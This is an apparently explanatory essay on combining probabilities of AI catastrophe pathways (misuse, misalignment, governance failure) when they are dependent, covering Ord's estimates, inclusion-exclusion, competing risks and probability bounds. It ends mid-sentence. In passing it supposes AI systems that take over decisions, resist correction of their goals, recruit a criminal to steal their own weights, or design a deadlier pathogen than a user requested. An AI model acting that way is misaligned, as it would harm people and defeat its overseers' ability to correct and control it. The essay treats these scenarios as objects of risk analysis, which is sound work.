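# Combining AI catastrophe pathways into one probability when the pathways are not independent

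## The problem of the overall figure

Artificial intelligence could lead to a catastrophe through several pathways. People could use AI systems to build weapons or seize power (misuse). A capable system could pursue goals that its developers never intended (misalignment). The institutions that should keep the technology in check could fail to do so (governance failure). Risk estimates often cover one pathway at a time because each requires different expertise. Many decisions, however, depend on the total probability, informally called p(doom), that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe within a stated period.

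The overall probability of catastrophe depends on the probability of each pathway and on whether one pathway ending badly is associated with a higher or lower chance that another does too. This relation is called dependence. Forecasters seldom model it and usually just make an assumption about it, often that the pathways are independent.

### What people use the total for

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about hazards that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. They argue that mitigation needs such numbers to decide which risks to address first, and to weigh one risk against another when a technology can both protect and harm. They judge methods partly by whether the results help people choose policies and explain the risk to outsiders.

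A total matters most when one decision affects every pathway. A foundation choosing between two research programmes can often manage with just the relative size of two risks. A government deciding whether to slow AI development as a whole needs the total, because a slowdown affects all the pathways together and the government must weigh the benefits it gives up against the whole risk. But ranking technologies by total risk alone leaves out their benefits. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that a technology, most obviously AI, may add to the risk and also bring humanity closer to what it could achieve.

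### Ord's one in ten and one in six

The best-known set of separate estimates with a total comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that each of a range of threats would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

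| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
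| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 |

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord calls these figures his own subjective estimates. He says it would have been almost irresponsible to call a risk serious for a whole book without telling the reader whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. His best guess of one in six already allows for people taking the danger more seriously. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would say about one in three. Allowing for this response introduces some dependence between the risks, since he expects near misses and public alarm to prompt more effort on both AI and engineered pandemics, the two largest named threats in the table.

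*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the chapter where Ord combines the risks, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". He does not specify how strong that correlation is. According to the notes, he recommends checking how the conclusions change if the risks are assumed to be independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. The notes also raise the question of whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably, which is still open.

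It is unclear whether Ord's total of one in six accounts for the expected correlation between the risks. Wiblin says in the interview that the entries add up to one in six, but they add up to 19%, which is nearer one in five. Treating the risks as independent gives 17.8%. One in six is 16.7%, which is lower than both figures and consistent with Ord having allowed for some positive correlation. But 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which also rounds to one in six. The entries are much too coarse to show which explanation is right. According to the caption to Ord's table, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), each entry could easily be three times higher or lower, and Aird finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the numbers had moved far.

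*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that Ord's book measures hazards as if they were nearly independent. The objection is reasonable when applied to the book's table, but less so when applied to his wider argument. In an interview with Fitch, Ord criticises the habit of dividing risks into silos and points to conditions that raise many of them at once.

The same difficulty arises within Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI. Aird could not tell whether it covers only systems that pursue the wrong goals, or also deliberate misuse and AI destabilising relations between states. If it covers all of them, Ord has already combined several pathways in his head. If it covers only the first, the total risk from AI is higher than one in ten, by an amount that depends on how likely the omitted pathways are and how they relate to the one he counted.

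### The terms and the formulas

A is the event that misuse leads to a catastrophe within the period, B is the event that misalignment does, and C is the event that governance failure does.

The marginal probability of B, written P(B), is the probability that misalignment leads to catastrophe, averaged over everything that might happen on the other pathways. With misuse as the only other pathway, the average is

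P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

(Textbooks call this the law of total probability. The name is an unlucky coincidence: "total probability" in the sense used here is something else, defined below.)

The expression P(B | A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A happens. The joint probability P(A ∩ B) is the probability that both happen. One definition ties them together, provided that P(A) is above zero:

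P(B | A) = P(A ∩ B) / P(A).

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying these gives 10%, the joint probability that people create such a system and humanity loses control. This is also the marginal probability of losing control in this way, since that cannot happen unless such a system exists.

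Two events A and B are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other: P(B | A) = P(B), or equivalently P(A ∩ B) = P(A) × P(B). Three events are independent if every pair satisfies this product rule and P(A ∩ B ∩ C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C), which pairwise independence does not guarantee.

The total probability is P(A ∪ B ∪ C), where the symbol ∪ means "or", with "both" allowed. For two events,

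P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B).

The subtraction is there because adding the marginals counts every world with both catastrophes twice. For three events,

P(A ∪ B ∪ C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A ∩ B) − P(A ∩ C) − P(B ∩ C) + P(A ∩ B ∩ C).

Adding the three marginal probabilities counts a world with all three catastrophes three times, and subtracting the three pairwise joint probabilities removes it three times, so the probability of all three together has to be added back once. This formula, called inclusion-exclusion, holds whatever the dependence between the pathways. Someone who supplies only the marginals leaves out the three pairwise joint probabilities and the triple one.

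### A running example

In this invented example, the marginal probability of catastrophe over one fixed period is 4% from misuse, 10% from misalignment and 6% from governance failure.

Adding them gives 20%. This is correct only if no two of the catastrophes can happen together. Under independence, the probability of escaping all three is the product of the separate chances of escape, and the total is

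1 − 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.188, or 18.8%.

Inclusion-exclusion gives the same result. The pairwise joint probabilities are 0.40%, 0.24% and 0.60%, and the joint probability of all three pathways is 0.024%, so the total is 20% − 1.24% + 0.024%, or about 18.8%.

The product has a second reading that needs no assumption of independence. The total always equals

1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | neither A nor B).

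If the 10% were the chance of a misalignment catastrophe given that misuse had not led to one, and the 6% were the chance of a governance catastrophe given that neither of the others had happened, then 18.8% would be exact however the pathways were related. An expert who hears the question as "supposing nothing else goes wrong, how likely is this?" is giving roughly this kind of conditional probability. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the wording of the question is the only way to tell which quantity the expert supplied. The three figures in the running example are marginal probabilities.

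The gap of 1.2 percentage points between adding the marginals and treating the pathways as independent is small compared with the uncertainty in the marginals themselves. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. But the gap grows quickly as the marginals increase. Tripling all three, which is Ord's own margin of error, gives 60% by addition and 49.5% under independence. Strong positive dependence could also pull the total well below the independent figure.

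Dependence also affects priorities. Ord holds that when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, praises his mathematics of combining risks but traces this rule to a source that states it as an unproven conjecture. A pathway's contribution also depends on the other pathways. Removing one pathway and leaving the others unchanged lowers the total only by the probability that this pathway alone would have led to catastrophe. Under independence, that is 9.0 points for misalignment, 5.2 for governance failure and 3.4 for misuse. These sum to 17.6 points, less than the 18.8% total, because in some worlds at least two pathways lead to catastrophe, and removing only one would not prevent it. Stronger positive dependence would make such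 worlds more common and each contribution smaller.

The four critics have a more basic doubt that no formula can resolve. They see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and they disagreed among themselves on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. This doubt is a reason for wide error margins, and perhaps for spending more on resilience. But it does not favour independence over any other assumption about how the pathways are related, and anyone who quotes a total has to make some such assumption.

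### Linked events and linked estimates

Two pathways can be linked because of how the world works. Ord's example is great-power war. He estimates that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, which on his total comes to more than one and a half percentage points. He reminded Fitch that scientists developed the atomic bomb during such a war. A great-power war in the coming decades could push states to turn AI into weapons, to deploy systems before testing them properly, and to abandon their agreements about the technology, which would make all three pathways more dangerous at once.

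Estimates can also move together when nothing in the world connects the events. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether present methods of building AI can ever produce systems powerful enough for a catastrophe of either kind, and gives this even odds. If they can, she puts misuse at 8% and misalignment at 20%, and treats the two as independent. If they cannot, she puts both at zero. Her marginals are then 4% and 10%, as in the running example. Her total for the pair is 26.4% in the one case and zero in the other, so 13.2% on average, whereas multiplying the marginals as if they were unrelated would give 13.6%. In general the difference is the covariance of the two estimates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together as the unknown fact varies:

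P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) − covariance.

The average hardly changes in this case. But the shared belief exposes the forecaster to a large revision, because one discovery would either double both of her estimates or reduce them to zero.

The two kinds of link call for different responses. Looking back at climate change, Ord distinguishes between lower emissions, which reduced the risk, and better measurements of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the risk had been smaller all along. Similarly, preventing a war would lower the probability of several catastrophes, while finding out how far present AI methods can go would only improve the estimates of those probabilities. Many inputs mix the two. Ord's 50% for the arrival of an AI more intelligent than humanity reflects uncertainty about both what the technology can do and how people will choose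 to develop it. When several experts share a belief about such an input, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

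## Defining the pathways so that they can be combined

Three probabilities can be combined only if each refers to a definite event. An estimator has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe, by when it must happen, and how much a pathway must contribute for the catastrophe to be attributed to it. These criteria have to be the same for every pathway, or the total will not be the probability of any event.

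### How much harm, and by when

The forum post *some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 for two levels of harm by 2100. Catastrophe means that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction means that it also falls by at least 95% within 25 years. The forecasts for AI were 6.16% for catastrophe and 3.39% for near-extinction, while those for nuclear war were 2.86% and 0.06%. The stricter threshold lowers the AI figure by almost half and the nuclear figure by a factor of almost fifty. Pathways within AI risk may differ in the same way. An engineered pathogen could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave billions alive, whereas an AI system that had taken control could prevent any recovery. A misuse estimate at the 10% threshold therefore should not be added to a misalignment estimate at the extinction threshold.

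Some definitions of AI catastrophe include outcomes other than mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future but may still live comfortably. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) counts only events that kill all or almost all humans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a much lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A future in which machines permanently rule a prosperous humanity is therefore a catastrophe under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition but not under Critch and Tsimerman's.

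Respondents do not reliably keep such events apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included a question on the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. The median was no higher for a broader question about the chance that future AI advances would cause the same outcome in any way, including through misuse.

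Forecasts with an end date need a rule for dating slow catastrophes. Suppose an AI system permanently takes control in 2095 and the last humans die in 2120. This future counts towards the probability of irreversible loss of control by 2100, but not the probability of extinction by then. Dating the catastrophe from the point of no return fits the idea of an existential catastrophe better, but that point is hard to observe. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a failure to recover by a chosen date does not show that recovery has become impossible.

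### When a catastrophe belongs to a pathway

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing such harm. It describes its four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Its example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

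Suppose a criminal asks a model for help with a pathogen, and the model, which has aims of its own, designs something far deadlier than the criminal wanted. If a pathway counts only when it starts a catastrophe, this catastrophe counts only as misuse. If contributing is enough, it counts as both misuse and misalignment. A stricter version of contribution is the legal "but-for" test, under which a pathway counts if the catastrophe would have been very unlikely without it. But if the criminal would have succeeded with an obedient model, and the misaligned model would have found another helper, then neither pathway was necessary and the catastrophe counts toward neither estimate.

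Suppose that such mixed cases make up 1% of all futures, and that the running example's 4% for misuse and 10% for misalignment both include them. The combined probability is then 13%. Adding the two figures gives 14% because it counts the mixed cases twice. If two teams work separately and each leaves the mixed cases to the other, they report 3% and 9%, which add up to 12% because neither figure includes the mixed cases. Treating the pathways as independent and multiplying 4% by 10% gives an overlap of 0.4% instead of 1%. Part of the dependence between pathways therefore comes from how the estimator defines them.

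Some cases fall outside both definitions. If a developer deliberately uses its own system to seize power, the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment under Google DeepMind's wording, because the developer intends it. The word "aligned" is also ambiguous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned systems create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, which makes sense only if a system can be aligned and still serve a tyrant. If alignment instead means compatibility with the flourishing of humanity, a system that serves a tyrant is misaligned.

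### Governance failure as a route and as a condition

Governance failure can be its own pathway to catastrophe. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, states program their red lines into fleets of drones, each automated response crosses another red line, and the escalation ends in a war that kills almost everyone. In another, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen. A developer seizing power is also a governance failure.

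Weak regulation can also be a condition that makes the other pathways more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki write a separate risk function for each of four pathways: autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. All four functions include a variable for the weakness of safeguards and governance. Weak regulation in this sense doesn't kill anyone directly, but it lets a criminal obtain a model that a better regulator would have kept secure, and the resulting catastrophe is classed as misuse.

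Using a single figure for both roles of governance failure counts some catastrophes twice. Suppose the 6% for governance failure in the running example consisted of 2% for wars and seizures of power and 4% for misuse and misalignment catastrophes that good governance would have prevented. The marginals for misuse and misalignment already include that 4%, because they cover badly governed worlds too. The three marginals should then sum to 16%, not 20%, and the total under independence should be 15.3%, not 18.8%. The 6% in the running example therefore covers only catastrophes that governance failure causes other than through misuse or misalignment. The effect of governance failure on those two pathways belongs in a model of shared causes.

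Ord made this distinction in his own estimates, though *The Precipice* left some readers unsure whether he had. In a comment on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), posted on 15 May 2024, he wrote that he had not included the risks' "roles as risk factors". His example was being on the brink of nuclear war, which raises existential risk even if the war never comes. If two governments on that brink rush an unsafe AI system into service and lose control of it, the catastrophe counts toward his estimate for AI, not his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

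This convention is right for a total because it counts each catastrophe once. But the 1 in 1,000 is only part of the benefit of ending the danger of nuclear war. Ord's separate estimate for great-power war, about a tenth of all existential risk, by contrast measures a risk factor. Adding it to his table would double-count most of it, because the entries for AI and pandemics already include that part.

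Recent taxonomies differ in where they put governance failure and in what they do about overlap.

| Taxonomy | Pathways | Where governance failure sits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Mostly structural risks | Allowed |
| Chin | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; geopolitical risk | Mostly geopolitical risk | No rule for sorting mixed cases |
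| Critch and Tsimerman | Unintentional killing; intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI | Mostly states and institutions | Removed by a fixed order |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure, competitive deployment | A variable in every pathway | Allowed |

### Branches whose probabilities add

Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by listing their categories in a fixed order, shown in the table, and putting each scenario into the first one that fits. The criminal with the misaligned model goes under individuals, because that category comes before AI. Someone who means to kill a few people and ends up killing everyone still counts as an intentional killer, as in the law of homicide. A machine economy that starves humanity without intent to kill goes under unintentional killing, so their category for AI is much narrower than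 misalignment.

In symbols, with misuse (A) first, misalignment (B) second and governance failure (C) last,

P(A ∪ B ∪ C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B).

The three terms on the right describe mutually exclusive futures, so the estimator can add them. If the pathways in the running example are independent, the terms are 4.0% for misuse, 9.6% for misalignment and 5.2% for governance failure, which sum to 18.8%. With the order reversed, governance failure gets 6.0%, misalignment 9.4% and misuse 3.4%, which also sum to 18.8%. The order changes each pathway's share of the total but not the total itself, so a pathway's share is a poor guide to how much effort it deserves.

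Splitting the future in this way still leaves the problem of dependence, because estimating the probability of misalignment without misuse requires a judgement about how the two are related. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think techniques that do not are possible in principle. An estimator who agrees would need to give misuse a higher probability if alignment succeeds than if it fails.

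Branches can also follow the course of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that arrive without one, such as a gradual loss of human influence:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no adequate recovery | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe).

Ord used a similar split for nuclear war and supervolcanoes. He explained in his 2024 comment that he assumed a collapse of civilisation was something like ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. If direct extinction has probability p, collapse without recovery adds 10p × 0.1 = p, and the total is 2p.

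Forecasters can also start with the total probability of catastrophe and divide it by cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. In June 2026 the forecast was 25%, from 468 forecasters. Multiplying such a share by the probability of any global catastrophe directly gives the probability of one due to AI failure. Forecasters still need a rule for catastrophes with mixed causes, since the answer must be either AI or something else.

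### The formula of Growiec and Prettner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build their estimate entirely from branches. They consider transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and ask how its arrival could end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

| Term | Probability that | Given that |
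|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Transformative AI arrives within the chosen period | (no condition) |
| p₂ | AI takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere | It has arrived |
| p₃ | Its goals conflict with human flourishing | It has taken over |
| p₄ | It will not correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong | It has taken over with goals that were right at first |

The product p₁p₂p₃ is the probability of a takeover by a system that has the wrong goals from the start. The other product covers the case where a system starts out well aligned, drifts or meets new circumstances, and resists correction. A system can't be both misaligned and well aligned at the start, so the two products can be added. If every term is 0.5, the products are 12.5% and 6.25%, which sum to about 19%.

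The multiplication needs no assumption of independence, but only because each term is conditional on the steps before it, which makes the inputs harder to supply than they look. Takeover includes people voluntarily handing over decisions under competitive pressure, so p₂ must cover that as well as a machine revolt. p₃ is the share of takeovers that are by misaligned systems, which can differ from the share of all transformative systems that are misaligned. Suppose half of transformative systems would be misaligned, and that a misaligned system takes over 80% of the time and an aligned one 40% of the time. Then p₂ is 0.6, and two thirds of takeovers are by misaligned systems, so p₃ is 0.67 rather than 0.5.

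The same care applies to p₄, which concerns only systems that began with the right goals. An estimator might think that 90% of misaligned systems would resist correction but only 30% of aligned ones would. With the other terms at 0.5, the correct input is 0.3 and the result is 16.25%. Using the average for all systems, 0.6, would give 20%.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four terms. They invented values to match well-known people's public estimates of the total, and their examples show that quite different situations can produce almost the same total. Setting every term at 0.5 gives 19%. The total is 19.5% if the technology is certain to arrive and there is a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that an initially aligned system resists correction. In the first case, delaying the technology could remove much of the risk, while in the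 second it is coming anyway and reducing the risk depends on keeping control of it.

The formula has two gaps as an estimate of the total risk over all pathways. First, it treats a takeover by a misaligned system as certain doom, and p₁ dates only the system's arrival, so an extinction decades after the deadline still counts. Second, Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and say that the total risk must therefore be higher. Misuse could be added to the branch where transformative AI arrives without taking over. With every term at 0.5, that branch covers 25% of futures, and the formula assigns no AI catastrophe to any of them. A misuse risk of 8% in that branch would add two percentage points to the total.

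### Catastrophes that rule out other catastrophes

Extinction can happen only once, so if a misused pathogen kills everyone in 2040, a system that would have escaped control in 2050 never does. Statisticians use the term competing risks for outcomes like these, where one prevents the others. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the medical version, in which a patient starts in one state and can move to either of two final states, such as death from the disease under study or death from something else.

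Each cause has a hazard rate, h(t), which is the rate at which it strikes at time t among those who have survived until then. The probability of surviving all three AI pathways up to time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ [h_A(t) + h_B(t) + h_C(t)] dt),

and the probability that misuse strikes first, and does so by T, is

F_A(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h_A(t) S(t) dt.

The factor S(t) is included because misuse can end the world at time t only if nothing has ended it earlier. The corresponding probabilities for the three pathways add up to the total probability, 1 − S(T), however the pathways depend on each other. Here the order of events in time prevents double counting, as an arbitrary order did in Critch and Tsimerman's list.

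When the probabilities are high, timing has a large effect on each pathway's share of the total. Suppose that, if each were the only danger, misuse would cause extinction in 20% of futures and misalignment in 50%, and that the two are independent. If all the danger from misuse comes first, misuse ends 20% of futures and misalignment ends half of the remaining 80%, which is 40%. If all the danger from misalignment comes first, misalignment ends 50% and misuse ends 10%. The total is 60% either way, but an expert asked for "the risk from misuse" could defend 20% or 10%.

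How the pathways are related depends partly on the threshold of harm, because a catastrophe that falls short of extinction can be followed by another. A reader of the 2023 Metaculus summary pointed out that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count by 2100. Forecasts of whether each catastrophe happens by 2100 can therefore overlap, unlike forecasts of which one happens first.

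Even a complete record of which cause struck first, and when, is not enough to determine the dependence between causes. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. He gave each individual a potential survival time for every cause, the age at which that cause would kill if it were the only danger. Observers see only the shortest of these times and the cause that goes with it. Tsiatis showed that for any such record, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same record. To construct it, one treats the observed hazard rate of each cause as the hazard rate of that cause acting alone. A good fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

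His example has two causes of death, and the probability of surviving cause 1 to age t₁ and cause 2 to age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term makes the causes dependent. If medicine eliminated cause 2, 36.8% of individuals would survive to age 10, but an analyst with perfect data who assumed independence would predict 13.5%. The dependent and independent models give the same predictions for everything anyone could observe while both causes are active, including that 0.7% of individuals survive to age 10. The same kind of error could distort an estimate of how much safer the world would be without one AI pathway.

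*On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) recounts Crowder's 1991 result that the joint distribution remains unknown even when the marginal distribution of each survival time is fully known. Later work has made progress by adding assumptions. For example, *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) develops assumptions that data can contradict but cannot directly confirm.

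There is much less evidence for AI than for medicine, because no AI pathway has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment of competing risks requires studying how one disease affects another, and quoted the question of whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. An equivalent question for AI is how a race between states changes the chance that a developer loses control of its system.

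## Bounding the total before assuming anything about dependence

An estimator who has marginal probabilities for three pathways, and no evidence about how they are related, can still set a floor and a ceiling on the total probability. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the function that would combine their four pathways as a placeholder because filling it in would require an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence, which these bounds do not need.

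### The Boole-Fréchet bounds

Every future with a misalignment catastrophe is a future with at least one catastrophe, so the total is at least P(B). The same goes for misuse and governance failure, so the total is at least the largest of the three marginals. It is at most their sum, because the sum counts every catastrophic future at least once:

max[P(A), P(B), P(C)] ≤ P(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≤ min[1, P(A) + P(B) + P(C)].

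The probability that all three catastrophes happen is at most the smallest marginal, since every such future is also a misuse future, a misalignment future and a governance future. The floor comes from the chances of escape. To avoid the triple catastrophe, humanity has to escape at least one pathway, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the three separate chances of escape, 3 − P(A) − P(B) − P(C). Taking this from 1 gives

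max[0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2] ≤ P(A ∩ B ∩ C) ≤ min[P(A), P(B), P(C)].

With n pathways, the 2 becomes n − 1. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces these limits to George Boole's work of 1854 and to Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no narrower limits are possible without information about dependence.

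In the running example, the total lies between 10% and 20%, and the probability that all three catastrophes happen lies between 0 and 4%. The total is 10% if the catastrophes are nested, meaning that misuse leads to catastrophe only in futures where governance failure does too, and governance failure only where misalignment does. All three then happen in 4% of futures. The total is 20% if no two catastrophes ever happen together, in which case all three can't happen either. Ord recommends checking both of these cases, full correlation and full anti-correlation, as well as independence, which gives a total of 18.8% and a 0.024% probability of all three.

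Assuming independence could therefore overstate the total by a factor of almost two, and understate the probability of all three pathways occurring by a factor of 167. The total is at most the sum of the marginals and at least the largest of them, so with three pathways the ceiling is never more than three times the floor. Under independence, the probability of all three is 4% × 10% × 6%. If the pathways are nested, it is 4%, which is 167 times larger. Dividing every marginal by ten would leave the total's range at a factor of two, from 1% to 2%, but would raise the 167 to nearly 17,000.

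Information about pairs of pathways narrows the two ranges unequally. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives limits for events that are independent in every pair but perhaps not as a group. With marginals this low, its formula allows the probability of all three occurring together to be anywhere from zero to 0.24%, the smallest of the pairwise joint probabilities. The total must then lie between 18.76% and 19.00%. Pairwise independence therefore fixes the total to within 0.24 percentage points, but still allows a triple catastrophe to be ten times as likely as under full independence.

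### The rule of sign

With the marginals fixed, positive dependence lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe and raises the probability of several together. For two events, positive dependence means that P(B | A) > P(B). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A ∩ B) > P(A) × P(B), so the joint probability is above its independent value. The total is P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B), so it is below its independent value by the same amount. Negative dependence reverses both inequalities. If half of all misuse catastrophes came with a misalignment catastrophe, the joint probability for that pair would be 2% instead of 0.4%, and the pair's total would be 12% instead of 13.6%.

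If only the sign of the dependence is known, the bounds are already narrower, and Ferson and colleagues give them. For misuse and misalignment, the total is between 10% and 13.6% if the dependence is positive, and between 13.6% and 14% if it is negative.

With three pathways, positive dependence within each pair does not guarantee a total below 18.8%. In the pairwise independent case with a total of 19.00%, slightly raising each pairwise joint probability would make every pair positively dependent but leave the total above 18.8%. The total is at most 18.8% if escaping some pathways never lowers the chance of escaping the next. The total is 1 minus the product of the successive chances of escape, and under this condition each of those chances is at least as high as the unconditional chance.

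The rule can seem wrong because linked risks seem more dangerous than separate ones. Discovering a link also often changes a marginal. Suppose an estimator puts misuse at 4%, and misalignment at 10% in futures without a misuse catastrophe. She then realises that a misuse catastrophe would raise the misalignment figure to 50%. Her marginal for misalignment becomes 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 50% = 11.6%. The pair's total is 13.6%, the same as it would be without the link, because all the additional misalignment catastrophes fall in futures that already have a misuse catastrophe.

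Dependence also doesn't change the average number of catastrophes per future, which is the sum of the marginals, here 0.2. If the pathways are mutually exclusive, 20% of futures contain one catastrophe each, whereas if they are nested, 10% of futures contain an average of two. Nesting is better if any one catastrophe means extinction, and worse if civilisation could recover from one catastrophe but not from two.

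### When no single pathway is enough

The effect of dependence reverses when harms have to add up. Suppose the 4%, 10% and 6% are the probabilities of lesser disasters, each killing 6% of the world's population, and that a catastrophe means at least 10% dead. It would then take two disasters to reach that threshold, or perhaps all three if each were smaller.

| Disasters needed for a catastrophe | Mutually exclusive | Independent | Nested | Full possible range |
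|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 18.8% | 10% | 10% to 20% |
| Two | 0 | 1.2% | 6% | 0 to 10% |
| Three | 0 | 0.024% | 4% | 0 to 4% |

Positive dependence now raises the total. When two disasters are needed, it goes from 1.2% under independence to 6% under nesting. The worst case is 10%, which occurs if every misalignment disaster coincides with either a misuse or a governance disaster, but those two never coincide with each other. The bottom row also describes a set of safeguards that must all fail. In finance, holders of a loan pool's safest tranches, the claims that absorb losses last, are similarly exposed to many loans defaulting together.

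Real pathways probably carry risks of both full catastrophes and lesser disasters. Suppose two pathways each have a 2% chance of a full catastrophe and a 20% chance of a lesser disaster, and two lesser disasters together amount to a catastrophe. If the pathways are independent, full catastrophes contribute about 4% and pairs of lesser disasters another 4%, for a total of about 8%. If the pathways always end in the same way, full catastrophes contribute only 2% but pairs of lesser disasters contribute 20%, for a total of 22%. Applying the rule of sign to full catastrophes alone would wrongly predict that this dependence lowers the total.

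### Negative dependence

A misuse disaster might frighten governments into halting AI development before anyone builds a system that could take control. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post, sets out conditions for this to work, including that the disaster comes early enough, that people blame AI for it, and that the blame turns into hostility to further development. An AI-assisted pandemic is unlikely to meet the last two. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and proving that an AI system helped to design a pathogen could be even harder. Governments would also want to use AI to respond to the outbreak. The post also describes a positive link, in which a severe pandemic overwhelms governments while AI development continues.

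*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a race between developers. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares the two positions, and a warning that raises everyone's estimate of that harm doesn't change the race. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race. The exception is a disaster severe enough to bring in new liability rules or a sharing of the winnings. Since the hope is that governments would respond in some such way, the model is more useful for identifying what a useful response would have to change than for showing that none would come.

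Strict central control could also reduce one risk and increase another. Davidson and Hadshar examine proposals to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly all intellectual work) into a single project. Fewer groups might then be able to steal dangerous models, but a small group could more easily use the project to seize power. They are unsure of the size of either effect, partly because a single project might attract more serious attacks, but they tentatively think merging would do more harm than good.

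Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that a would-be dictator cannot use a system that does not obey. This kind of misuse therefore requires alignment to have succeeded at least roughly, while a takeover by the system itself requires alignment to have failed. They treat the relationship as a tradeoff that varies with circumstances, not as a logical necessity.

While the marginals are low, none of these links can raise the total much. If misuse and misalignment ruled each other out completely, the pair's total would rise only from 13.6% to 14%. Rare events seldom coincide anyway, so there is little overlap to remove. The correlation between two events shows the same asymmetry:

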